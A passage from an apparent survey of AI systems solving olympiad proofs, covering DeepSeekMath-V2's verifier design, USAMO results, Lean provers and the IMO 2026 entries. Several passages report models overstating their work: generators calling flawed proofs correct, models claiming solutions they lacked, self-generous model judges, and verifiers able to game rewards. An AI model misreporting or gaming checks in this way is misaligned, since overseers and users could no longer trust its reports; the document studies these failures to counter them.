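provided that the analysis had the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof, for example, gets a reward of 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason. Such a verifier would be useless for refinement, because the model would try to fix errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems reported in an analysis are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On test proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

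The third part is the generator, which writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to assess itself honestly. Its reward is

0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

The second part is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the analysis. If the meta-verifier always gives full marks, the rewards come out as follows:

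| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure is always better than bluffing, but a correct proof is worth much more than either, so the generator does best when it looks for and fixes flaws in its own proof before answering.

A model that learns to satisfy a verifier may also learn to exploit its weaknesses, so the verifier has to improve along with the generator. New proofs from a better generator contain subtler errors, which make them good training material for the verifier, but the proofs must first be labelled. The team automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every complaint. A proof received the lowest score given by any analysis if enough of the analyses with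 that score held up, or a 1 if no complaint held up. The team discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts.

In each training round, the team improved the verifier, used it as the starting point for the generator, and then combined the abilities of both in the starting point for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels completely replaced human ones. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with the experts' judgement, which matters because a shared blind spot could otherwise have spread from one round to the next.

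For the hardest problems, the final model runs a much larger loop than Huang and Yang's. It writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in all. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that identify flaws. From each proof-analysis pair, it writes a new proof. The loop stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

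Shao and colleagues' model completely solved Problems 1 to 5 of IMO 2025, according to experts who assessed the results for them. It also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it couldn't solve, such as IMO Problem 6, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proof.

All of these contests ended before DeepSeek released the model, so their solutions were already public. The 2025 Putnam was a cleaner test. MathArena used DeepSeek's search procedure with a related model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and submitted the proofs to the organisers. The official graders knew that an AI had written them, but not which one. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the graders gave the proofs 86%, a score that would have placed among the top three human participants.

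The approach has also spread to smaller models. Moshkov and colleagues, whose NVIDIA system was an official entry at IMO 2026, credit Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) with showing that compact models can come close to the best open models at writing proofs. They also point to Nomos, which got top results on the 2025 Putnam without refinement. It wrote many proofs in parallel, scored them and consolidated the results.

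### From 5% to 95% on the US olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) also has six proof problems worth seven points each, and its top scorers compete for places on the American IMO team. Petrov and colleagues began testing models on the March 2025 problems within hours of their release, and the first results were very poor. Over the following months, the team tested eleven models, with four attempts per problem and two human graders for each solution. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models earned full marks.

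The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2, in which it said it couldn't find a rigorous proof. Petrov and colleagues also found signs of training on final answers. Many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5, but gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

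A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, the equivalent of 40 of 42 points. The table sets some of the 2026 scores that Dekoninck and colleagues report next to the 2025 scores that Petrov and colleagues reported for older models from the same developers:

| USAMO 2025 | Score | USAMO 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22% | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% |
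| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |

The starting point depends on which models count as available before the 2025 contest. Dekoninck and colleagues put the best model released by then at just under 5%. Petrov and colleagues treat Gemini 2.5 Pro as already public, which would put the starting point at about 25%. The improvement within a year is very large either way.

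The grading also changed in 2026. Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded every proof first, and the lowest score counted, because model judges tend to be too generous. MathArena's team then reviewed every solution by hand. For the two geometry problems, where many proofs contained pages of algebra, the reviewers relied on the errors that at least one model had found, so an error that all three missed could have gone unnoticed.

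The model judges were far better than those of 2025, but not equally good. Claude Opus 4.6's final score after human review was 47.0%. GPT-5.4 had given it the same score, while Claude had given itself 58.9% and Gemini had given it 66.1%. All three judges scored GPT-5.4's proofs within one percentage point of the final 95.2%, so its high score doesn't depend on its being one of the judges.

The reviewers also found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of the other models, and unlike the terse notes that OpenAI's experimental model had produced at IMO 2025. GPT-5.5 later raised the score to 98.2%. MathArena has since replaced its olympiad tests with questions from new research papers.

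## Formal provers after 2024: Seed-Prover, Aristotle and AxiomProver

Work on formal proving continued after language models reached gold at the 2025 contest with proofs in prose. At that contest, Seed-Prover, a Lean system from the Chinese company ByteDance, received 30 officially graded points. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems. A year later, AxiomProver solved all six. Seed-Prover and Aristotle also reason in prose, at much greater length than AlphaProof did, and use Lean to check which parts of their reasoning are correct.

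### Seed-Prover's 30 points

ByteDance took part by invitation. Its experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and one of the company's general models proposed answers for the problems that needed one. The breakdown below combines the company's announcement, ByteDance Seed (2025), with its paper on the system, *Seed-Prover* (2025).

| Problem | Search time | Length of Lean proof | Points |
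|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished after four extra days | 4,000 lines | 2 |
| 2 | 2 seconds (geometry engine) | – | 7 |
| 3 | 3 days | 2,000 lines | 7 |
| 4 | 3 days | 4,000 lines | 7 |
| 5 | Within a day | Not stated | 7 |
| 6 | Not solved | – | 0 |

Seed-Prover's total was a silver score that year, five points below the gold cutoff. It presumably received its two points on Problem 1 for the correct construction, which it found before the 18 July deadline. It proved Problem 1 after the deadline, and had then solved the same five problems as Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model, though those two had worked within the students' time limit.

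### Proofs made of lemmas

AlphaProof gets a response from Lean after every tactic. Seed-Prover instead writes a whole proof and then submits it, which leaves more room for planning, but a single mistake is enough for Lean to reject the proof. ByteDance's remedy was to train the model to state and prove useful intermediate claims, or lemmas, before the main theorem. For Problem 3, about the bonza functions, such a file could look like this:

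```lean
lemma value_divides (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : Bonza f)
    (a : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) : f a ∣ a ^ a := by
  sorry

theorem upper_bound (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : Bonza f)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : f n ≤ 4 * n := by
  sorry
```

Here `Bonza f` stands for the condition in the problem. If Lean accepts the lemma's proof but rejects the theorem's proof, the system keeps the lemma and can use it in any later attempt.

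Seed-Prover has three settings for test-time compute. In the light setting, it makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and rewrites each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what it has tried. It therefore produces at most 256 proofs. This setting solves one problem from 2022 that, without the rewriting, required a limit of 8,192 attempts.

The medium setting also runs a separate light search on any lemma that the main attempt states but can't prove. Proofs found this way go back into the main attempt. This was enough to solve Problem 5.

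In the heavy setting, Seed-Prover starts by making about 5,000 guesses about the problem, without committing to a plan for solving it. If the problem is about functions, a natural guess is that f never repeats a value. This is false for bonza functions, because the function that is always 1 is bonza. Another guess might be that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p for every prime p, which is true and useful. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove every guess, adds the proved ones to a pool of lemmas, and makes new guesses based on them. After days of this, the pool contains several thousand facts. The system discards the irrelevant and easy ones and passes a few hundred of the best to the medium setting for a final attempt. ByteDance's team found that the lemmas the model had rarely proved were often the crucial ones.

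In training, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. The prompts randomly included hints, failed attempts, proved lemmas and error messages, so the model learned to use the material it would later get during a search.

A separate program, Seed-Geometry, handled geometry. It works much like AlphaGeometry and solved 43 of the 50 older IMO geometry problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2.

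Seed-Prover solved 121 of 155 past IMO problems. It proved 72 of 85 in algebra and 42 of 55 in number theory, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. It also solved only 30 of 100 problems on a combinatorics benchmark. Combinatorics had also been AlphaProof's weak subject a year earlier.

### Aristotle: planning in prose, searching in Lean

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system closer to AlphaProof. Like AlphaProof, it searches tactic by tactic and works on the hardest subgoal first. Its network has over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion, and reasons in prose before choosing a tactic. The search also merges positions that differ only superficially, and it can try to prove a goal's negation and abandon the line if it succeeds.

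On hard problems, a second component plans the proof:

1. A language model writes a proof in prose.
2. It breaks this proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean reports any errors in these statements, and the model corrects them.

The search then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It then revises the plan, since the strategy may have been wrong or the steps too large.

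Errors in these translations can't lead Lean to accept a false main theorem. A mistranslated lemma may be false, in which case Aristotle won't prove it, or true but useless. Only the statement of the main theorem has to match the original problem, and Harmonic's staff translated that by hand.

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle keeps training during the contest, but it learns from its own searches on the problem and its lemmas rather than from variants of the problem. So a trick that proves a lemma in one plan can help with a lemma in another. Aristotle's geometry solver is again separate and runs outside Lean.

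Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO. On Problem 3 it defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1, which does not appear in the problem statement but is also central to Gemini's prose proof. On Problem 1 it found a more algebraic proof using permutations, avoiding the geometric argument that a line meets at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but tedious to prove in Lean.

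Problem 4 is the clearest example of what Lean adds. It concerns infinite sequences of positive integers in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. A sequence that starts at 6 stays there, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. One that starts at 10 goes to 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, then to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and stops, because 7 has only one proper divisor. One of Aristotle's prose drafts argued that if the sequence ever falls, it becomes strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only by eventually becoming constant.

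This is wrong in two ways. A single decrease doesn't imply that the next number will also be smaller, and a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant. A hurried grader might miss both errors because the conclusion sounds right and the strategy is sound. Lean could not accept the argument in this form, and Aristotle filled the gaps while formalising it, keeping the main idea. In a generate-verify-refine loop, the same repair would depend on a verifier model detecting the errors.

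Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs, and Aristotle, which writes one step at a time, each solved five problems at about the same time. The Harmonic Team think the crucial features are the ones the two systems share, such as planning lemmas in prose and training on Lean's feedback. This seems plausible, although neither company published an experiment on the IMO problems with those features removed.

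### Faster provers and AxiomProver

Speed was the most obvious weakness of the 2025 provers. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported Lean proofs of the same five problems in 16.5 hours. Solutions had been public since July, so the result is better evidence of speed than of problem-solving ability. The new version also solved 11 of the 12 problems from that month's Putnam competition within nine hours.

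*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) attributes part of the gain to calling Lean at better moments. Step-by-step provers call it too often and whole-proof provers too rarely, so the new model submits one lemma at a time to Lean. It can also search Mathlib for a theorem instead of relying on memory, and run Python to test an idea. A second model turns prose proofs into outlines of lemmas. In training, an outline earned a reward only if Lean accepted its structure, a prose prover found no false lemma in it, and a scoring model rated it as making the problem easier. If a lemma is too hard, the system splits it again.

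The startup Axiom Math describes its AxiomProver as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble", meaning that several model-driven programs work on a problem together. AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems by the end of the December 2025 contest and solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The twelve included a geometry problem that the company had thought out of reach because AxiomProver had no geometry engine.

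By 17 July 2026, Axiom had published Lean-checked solutions to all six problems of that year's IMO, before Huawei and RedNote announced their officially graded 42 points. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported in May that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in prose, and it writes the Lean statement itself and develops the proof.

Axios also reported that five journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs. By autumn, Axiom was using the system mostly on research. In one project, staff formalised a published proof of a theorem used in the classification of finite simple groups, and found counterexamples to one of the proof's assertions. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* explains that the theorem still holds because other proofs exist. The company's mathematicians also developed a new argument, which AxiomProver formalised. Several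 other entries in *Selected publications* are only conditionally verified, because their Lean proofs assume results from the literature that nobody has formalised yet.

Machine checking is particularly valuable when a system tries many problems and solves few. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 353 Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and solved the nine mentioned earlier. If the agent had written its proofs in prose, mathematicians might have had to read hundreds of plausible wrong proofs to find nine correct ones. A simpler agent that alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest.

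### Long proofs and incomplete checks

A problem from the 2025 Putnam shows how much longer a formal proof can be. Two players start with a string of n zeros and take turns. A move changes one digit by 1, keeping it between 0 and 2, and must produce a string that hasn't appeared before. A player who can't move loses.

The second player can always win by switching the first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This rule pairs up all the strings except the starting one, so whenever the first player reaches a new string, its partner is still unused and the second player can move there.

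That is a complete proof in prose, except that it doesn't mention that the game must end because there are finitely many strings. AxiomProver's version has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems and took 165 minutes. ByteDance puts the usual ratio at 4 to 10 lines of code per line of ordinary mathematics, but strategies in games are especially awkward to formalise, and an automatic prover does not need to keep its proofs short.

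Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 is 96,000 characters long. In *Harmonic*, a discussion thread started by Meiburg (2025), one Lean user compared this with the longest IMO solution in an existing collection, which had 47,000. Myers pointed out that people had shortened the older solutions during review and moved useful lemmas into Mathlib, while an AI has to include everything its proof needs. He also found the new proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's.

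People in the thread also raised a more serious question, which was whether some of Aristotle's proofs counted as checked. These proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a calculation into a program, runs it and accepts the result. The kernel doesn't check the calculation, so the proof also depends on the compiler. Meiburg, who worked on Aristotle, counted one use in Problem 3 and fifteen across two proofs of Problem 4. Most were for trivial claims, such as that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times.

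Kim Morrison reviewed them and found them correct, although two relied on the default value that Lean returns after an internal error. Harmonic's chief executive said the company could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance. Myers argued that a proof that needs this kind of manual review is an informal solution, and that proofs from geometry engines are also informal because they take some information from a diagram.

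The mathematics of these solutions isn't seriously in doubt, but "formally verified" can mean several levels of assurance. By Myers's strict definition, neither Seed-Prover nor Aristotle had formal proofs of all five problems.

### Does the Lean statement match the problem?

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Myers wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that formal proofs would be easier to mark than prose, provided their statements were correct. This condition caused trouble, partly because each company wrote its own formal statements of the problems. A company could state Problem 1, for example, in terms of lines in the plane or pairs of whole numbers, and one version may be much easier to prove in Lean than the other.

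In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published a neutral set of Lean statements and said that companies that didn't use a common version would deserve criticism for "evading comparability". Harmonic's chief executive replied that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements. Myers recalled that the IMO had been prepared to supply them, but the AI companies had asked only for the English text.

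He also asked whether Aristotle had worked in "easy mode", since the published files already contained the answers. All five non-geometry problems that year asked for an answer as well as a proof. Harmonic said that a separate system had found the answers and given the prover nothing else. AlphaProof had used a similar division of labour, so the complaint is mainly about disclosure. Harmonic didn't explain how the other system worked, and another participant noticed that the published statement files didn't match the statements in the solution files.

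Automatic translation often produces formal statements that don't match the original problems. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and reports running Aristotle on 100 of the translations. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided, and the other 56 were apparently false or trivially mistranslated. Even when a capable prover can't prove a statement, it can expose a bad translation by finding a counterexample.

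Some mismatches between a Lean statement and the original problem are harmless. Problem 2 of 2026 places two points strictly inside certain triangles, while the Lean version in *MechGeo* (2026) also allows them to lie on the edges. The Lean theorem includes every case in the original, so its proof implies the original claim. A translation that assumed more than the problem does would leave some cases unproved. MechGeo's proof has 569 lines and took about 82 minutes. It uses ordinary Lean with only the standard axioms, so at least some olympiad geometry no longer needs a separate engine.

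Magenta, released in September 2026, tries to automate the comparison between a Lean statement and the original problem (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *MAGENTA*). It divides the work among several language models. One solves the problem in prose, another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer, and a third writes the formal proof. Before the proof begins, a judge checks the Lean statement against the original problem. The judge has instructions not to solve the problem itself, and to accept a faithful statement even if its answer is wrong, because the proof will then fail anyway.

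If Lean rejects a proof, another judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the code. Code errors go back to the prover, and mathematical errors to the model that wrote the prose solution.

To measure the effect of the statement judge, Leang and colleagues switched it off on the 30 short-answer problems of the 2026 AIME.

| | Problems with a Lean-checked proof | Of these, with a wrong answer |
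|---|---|---|
| With the statement judge | 19 | 0 |
| Without it | 11 | 5 |

In those five cases, Lean correctly verified proofs of statements that differed from the problems. The number of proofs also fell without the judge, probably because some mistranslated statements were false and so could not be proved.

Magenta also solved all six IMO 2026 problems, using a model with only 7 billion parameters to write the prose solutions. It needed an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction per problem. When the team instead sampled 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem without feedback, Lean verified a solution to only one of the six. However, other models wrote the formal statements and proofs, and the attempt came two months after the contest.

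Even after Lean had accepted the proofs, the prose solutions didn't always support the same conclusions as the formal ones. The team therefore added a final judge, a model with 375 billion parameters, to compare the two and reject a solution if the formal proof omitted or changed a substantial part of the prose argument. Leang and colleagues report that the judge's feedback made the prose solutions more complete, but they don't give its error rate. An answer key could reveal a mistranslation on the AIME, but three of the 2026 IMO problems ask only for a proof, so a person still has to read the Lean statement to be sure that it matches the original problem.

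## Huawei and RedNote at IMO 2026: 42 out of 42

In July 2026, two AI systems became the first to receive full marks from the IMO's own graders. One came from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and the other from RedNote, the Shanghai company behind the social network Xiaohongshu. The olympiad ended on Monday 20 July, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's result was public on Tuesday and RedNote's by Wednesday morning. Seven students also scored 42, including three members of the Chinese team.

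### The conditions for AI entrants

There were no formal rules for AI participation in 2025, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. The 2026 procedure seems to have been more orderly, but the IMO doesn't appear to have published its rules for AI entrants, so the details come from the companies and the press.

*小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), gives the fullest description of the process. The AI teams received each day's problems in English after the students had finished that day's exam, and had to return their solutions as PDF files by a deadline. The model had to read the problems and write the proofs itself, while staff could only keep the system running. IMO graders from several countries then marked the solutions by the usual standards.

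Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA, another official entrant, report that the organisers supplied the problems as LaTeX files, the usual format for mathematical documents, and that NVIDIA's system had the students' limit of four and a half hours per session. Huawei and RedNote presumably had the same limit.

Handing over the problems late protects the students' exam, but contestants and coaches start discussing solutions online soon after the exam ends. A system with internet access could find those solutions while it is still working. NVIDIA's system had no internet access, but it is less clear what access the two Chinese systems had.

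The two systems also had tools that students may not use. RedNote's system ran Python programs, and Huawei's used several kinds of mathematical software. Their perfect scores were therefore earned on the same problems and under the same marking standards as the students' scores, but not under quite the same working conditions.

There seems to be no public list of the AI entrants. An AFP report carried by GMA Network described Huawei and RedNote as the first AI labs to announce their scores and said that others might follow. NVIDIA later did. It isn't publicly clear whether Google or OpenAI entered. The known official results are:

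| Entrant | Points | Model | Tools | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 42 | openPangu 2.0 Pro, according to one weak source | Symbolic computation, geometric drawing | Short description |
| RedNote | 42 | A branch of dots3-note Preview | Python | Proof of Problem 3, weights of a related model |
| NVIDIA | 30 | Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra | None | Proofs, weights, training data, code |

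Problems 3 and 6 account for the whole 12-point gap. NVIDIA's system got one point on each and full marks on the other four.

### RedNote's loop

RedNote's AI laboratory, dots studio, entered a system called dots-note-3.0. It consisted of a language model and a harness, the program that organises the model's attempts, tools and checks. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), dots studio said that the model was a branch of dots3-note Preview and that the harness was purpose-built.

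The system worked in ordinary prose, without Lean or any other proof checker. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心), describes a generate-verify-refine loop like the one Huang and Yang built around public models a year earlier. RedNote's version can also combine ideas from several rounds into one proof and run Python.

Python can refute a wrong guess before the model spends hours trying to prove it, though it can't prove a statement about all n. On Problem 6 of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck on the diagonal arrangement, but a short program that tried all 24 arrangements of holes in a 4 × 4 grid would have found a better one. A counterexample from a program is hard to overlook, even for a verifier that tends to miss the same errors as the writer.

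dots studio calls its loop "recursive self-critique" and considers it a precondition for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better. The IMO result is only modest evidence for that larger idea. It shows that the system could produce correct proofs, with some mixture of good first drafts and successful repairs, but not that the model itself became more capable. An experiment with the loop switched off would show how much the repairs contributed.

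The laboratory's next target is everyday work that has no answer key. Its benchmark VibeLifeBench has 200 tasks in areas such as home renovation, travel and job hunting, with a median simulated duration of 29 days. A renovation plan is harder to judge than a proof because it involves trade-offs between price, taste and durability.

### The model that RedNote released

On 14 August, RedNote released dots3-note Preview for anyone to download. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) describes it as a model from the same series as the contest model, with 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. It uses about 6% of its parameters to process each token, which reduces the computation needed. It can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once, and its licence permits commercial use.

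RedNote's model is the lightest in its family, which also includes jazz and aria. The model card, dots studio's *dots3 note prev* (2026), gives an example of running a compressed version on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which fit in a single server. NVIDIA's contest models were considerably larger, with 550 billion parameters each, 55 billion of them active, so size doesn't explain RedNote's higher score. Better training, a better harness and access to Python could each have helped, but nothing published so far separates their effects.

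The contest system used a different branch of the model from the released preview weights and ran it inside a special harness, so giving the preview the six problems would not repeat the experiment. A technical report would normally give the number of drafts, the amount of computing power and the rule for choosing a final proof. dots studio had promised one, but according to DataNorth it had not come out as of 17 August.

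### Problem 3: the stick game

RedNote did publish its proof of Problem 3, the stick-cutting game. Liu Bang marks up to n points, Xiang Yu then marks up to n more, and Liu Bang has first choice of the pieces. The task is to show that the most he can guarantee is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick.

Liu Bang's best plan is to make each piece half as long as the one before. For n = 2, the lengths are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If Xiang Yu halves the two longest pieces, he leaves two pieces of length 2/7 and three of length 1/7. Liu Bang gets 2/7 + 1/7 + 1/7 = 4/7, which matches the formula.

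The proof has to cover every possible set of cuts by Xiang Yu. Jiqizhixin reports that human solvers usually turn the problem into one about connections in a graph. One such argument goes as follows:

- Choose the unit of length so that Liu Bang's pieces are 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ. They add up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, so he gets at least 2ⁿ if he finishes at least 1 ahead.
- After Xiang Yu's cuts, there are at most 2n + 1 pieces. Sort them by length and pair the longest with the second longest, the third with the fourth, and so on. If both players always take the longest piece left, Liu Bang's lead is the sum of the differences within the pairs, plus the last piece if it has no partner.
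- Draw a dot for each of the n + 1 original pieces. For each pair, draw a line between the dots that its two pieces came from. There are at most n lines, fewer than the number of dots, so at least one connected group of dots has no loop.
- Colour the dots in that group red and blue so that every line joins a red dot to a blue one. The total lengths of the red and blue pieces can differ by no more than Liu Bang's lead, because the two halves of each pair are on opposite sides and mostly cancel out.
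- The red and blue totals are sums of different powers of 2, so they differ by at least 1. Liu Bang's lead is therefore at least 1.

dots-note-3.0 did this half of the proof by induction instead. It started from a similar sequence of shrinking pieces, then proved that the total length Liu Bang loses stays below the same limit however Xiang Yu cuts.

The other half must show that Xiang Yu can always hold Liu Bang to this amount. In his solution notes, Evan Chen warns against a common attempt that always uses the two longest pieces. Looking at all the pieces together is safer.

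If Liu Bang leaves at most n pieces, Xiang Yu halves every one and they share the stick equally. If there are n + 1 pieces, they can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ different groups, counting the empty one. The groups' total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two of these totals must differ by at most

d = 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

Xiang Yu ignores any pieces that the two groups share and lays the rest of each group end to end, one row above the other. He cuts each row wherever the other has a join or ends. The resulting pieces form equal pairs, with at most one left over, no longer than d. He then halves all the pieces outside the two rows. If one row is empty, the other contains a piece no longer than d, and he leaves that piece alone and halves the rest. This never takes more than n cuts. Everything except the leftover piece comes in equal pairs, so Liu Bang gets at most (1 + d)/2, which equals 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

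NetEase quotes two gold medallists of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad on the model's solution. Liu Hanzuo called it correct, beautiful, and concise even by IMO standards. Wang Qiantong thought human contestants would struggle to think of this approach. Both comments come from coverage celebrating RedNote's result, and the graph argument is also short, so the solution's special elegance is partly a matter of taste. The seven points are better evidence that the proof is complete.

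### Huawei's competition agent

Huawei entered an agent under the name of its assistant Xiaoyi, called Celia outside China. 财讯网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a reprint of Huawei's announcement, says that the IMO invited the company to take part and quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming that "the solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score". His statement is appropriately limited to the solutions, since graders can check whether they are correct but not how the system produced them.

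Most of what is public about the method comes from a trade-press article by Zhong Junbo, 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. It describes three components:

- Problem modelling turns the prose statement into a formal representation.
- A long-reasoning engine works through many steps and can go back to check intermediate results.
- A tool framework lets the agent call outside programs for tasks such as symbolic computation and geometric drawing.

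A symbolic program can expand a long polynomial without errors. A drawing can show whether three points seem to lie on a line before the agent tries to prove it.

"Formal representation" could mean Lean, a geometry language like AlphaGeometry's, or a list of variables and equations. With Lean, the agent could have had a kernel check its proofs before submitting them, as Aristotle did in 2025, but with equations alone it would still have had to judge most of its reasoning itself. In any case, the graders marked written solutions, so the agent had to produce a proof that people could read.

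The underlying model is also uncertain. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* names Huawei's open model openPangu 2.0 Pro and links the result to the company's Ascend chips. This is plausible, but the page has no named author.

Zhong stresses that Huawei optimised the agent for competitions and that it was not a general-purpose model. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the ordinary Xiaoyi assistant does mathematics. Huawei told Zhong that it was already trying out parts of the technology in education and scientific computing.

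### Two claims to be first

Press reports differed on which company was first. The South China Morning Post credited RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI model, while Zhong wrote that Huawei had achieved one first. Huawei itself claimed the first perfect score by an AI agent. RedNote, as quoted by AFP, said that no "large language model" had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging.

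The distinction between an agent and a language model does little to separate the two entries. RedNote's entry was also an agent, since its harness let the model run programs and revise its work over many rounds, and Huawei's agent probably had a language model at its centre. Huawei announced its score less than a day before RedNote did, but both scores come from the same contest, so it is fairer to say that they share the record.

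NetEase called RedNote's dots-note-3.0 the first Chinese model with an officially certified gold-level score, and the second in the world after Google's Gemini. That is wrong if Huawei's entry counts as a model, because Huawei's 42 points had been public since the previous evening.

Huawei and RedNote's results in 2026 were the first AI scores of 42 out of 42 under the IMO's own grading. AxiomProver's Lean proofs of all the problems were already online, but they had not been officially marked. Gemini Deep Think had received an official gold-level score in 2025.

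## NVIDIA's Nemotron system at IMO 2026: an official entry with published methods

NVIDIA's system scored 30 points under official grading at the 2026 contest, one more than the gold cutoff. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. Without those two points, it would have scored 28 and earned silver.

Huawei and RedNote scored higher than NVIDIA but published little about their methods. NVIDIA released its whole system and a record of the computing power used, and Moshkov and colleagues tested many of their design choices in separate experiments. Of the official entries in 2026, NVIDIA's shows by far the most clearly how a system that works only in prose behaves under contest conditions.

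### Three versions of one model

The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. One is the unchanged base model, which is meant for general uses such as chatbots and agents. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 ultra 550b a55b* (2026) gives the model's release date as 4 June, the month before the contest. The team trained the other two from the base model as specialists, one with supervised examples and one with reinforcement learning.

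In supervised training, a model learns to imitate texts. These texts came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's open model, which wrote proofs for 15,879 hard problems and revised the unsuccessful ones up to three times. It also graded proofs and reviewed the gradings. After filtering, the team had 414,890 examples:

- 58,543 proofs
- 67,971 revisions of earlier proofs
- 236,360 gradings of proofs
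- 52,016 reviews of gradings

More than half of the examples therefore teach the model to grade proofs rather than write them. *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math SFT*, the description NVIDIA published with this version, reports 39 billion tokens in total, or about 94,000 per example. That is nearly three times the limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that Huang and Yang had to work around.

For the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote 16 proofs of each problem and a judge model scored them. The model can't learn from comparing proofs that all get the same score, so the team kept only the 9,597 problems that the base model solved some of the time.

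The reward mostly follows DeepSeekMath-V2 but omits the part for accurate self-assessment. DeepSeek's scheme still gave 0.24 for a worthless proof if the model correctly rated it as worthless, while NVIDIA's gives nothing for such a proof, however the model rates it. This probably matters little here, because the system uses separate grading requests to decide whether a proof is good.

### From 384 drafts to one submission

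The system handles each problem separately, in four steps:

1. Each of the three versions writes 16 proofs with each of eight different instructions, which makes 384 drafts.
2. The two specialists grade every proof eight times each. A grade is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are 1.
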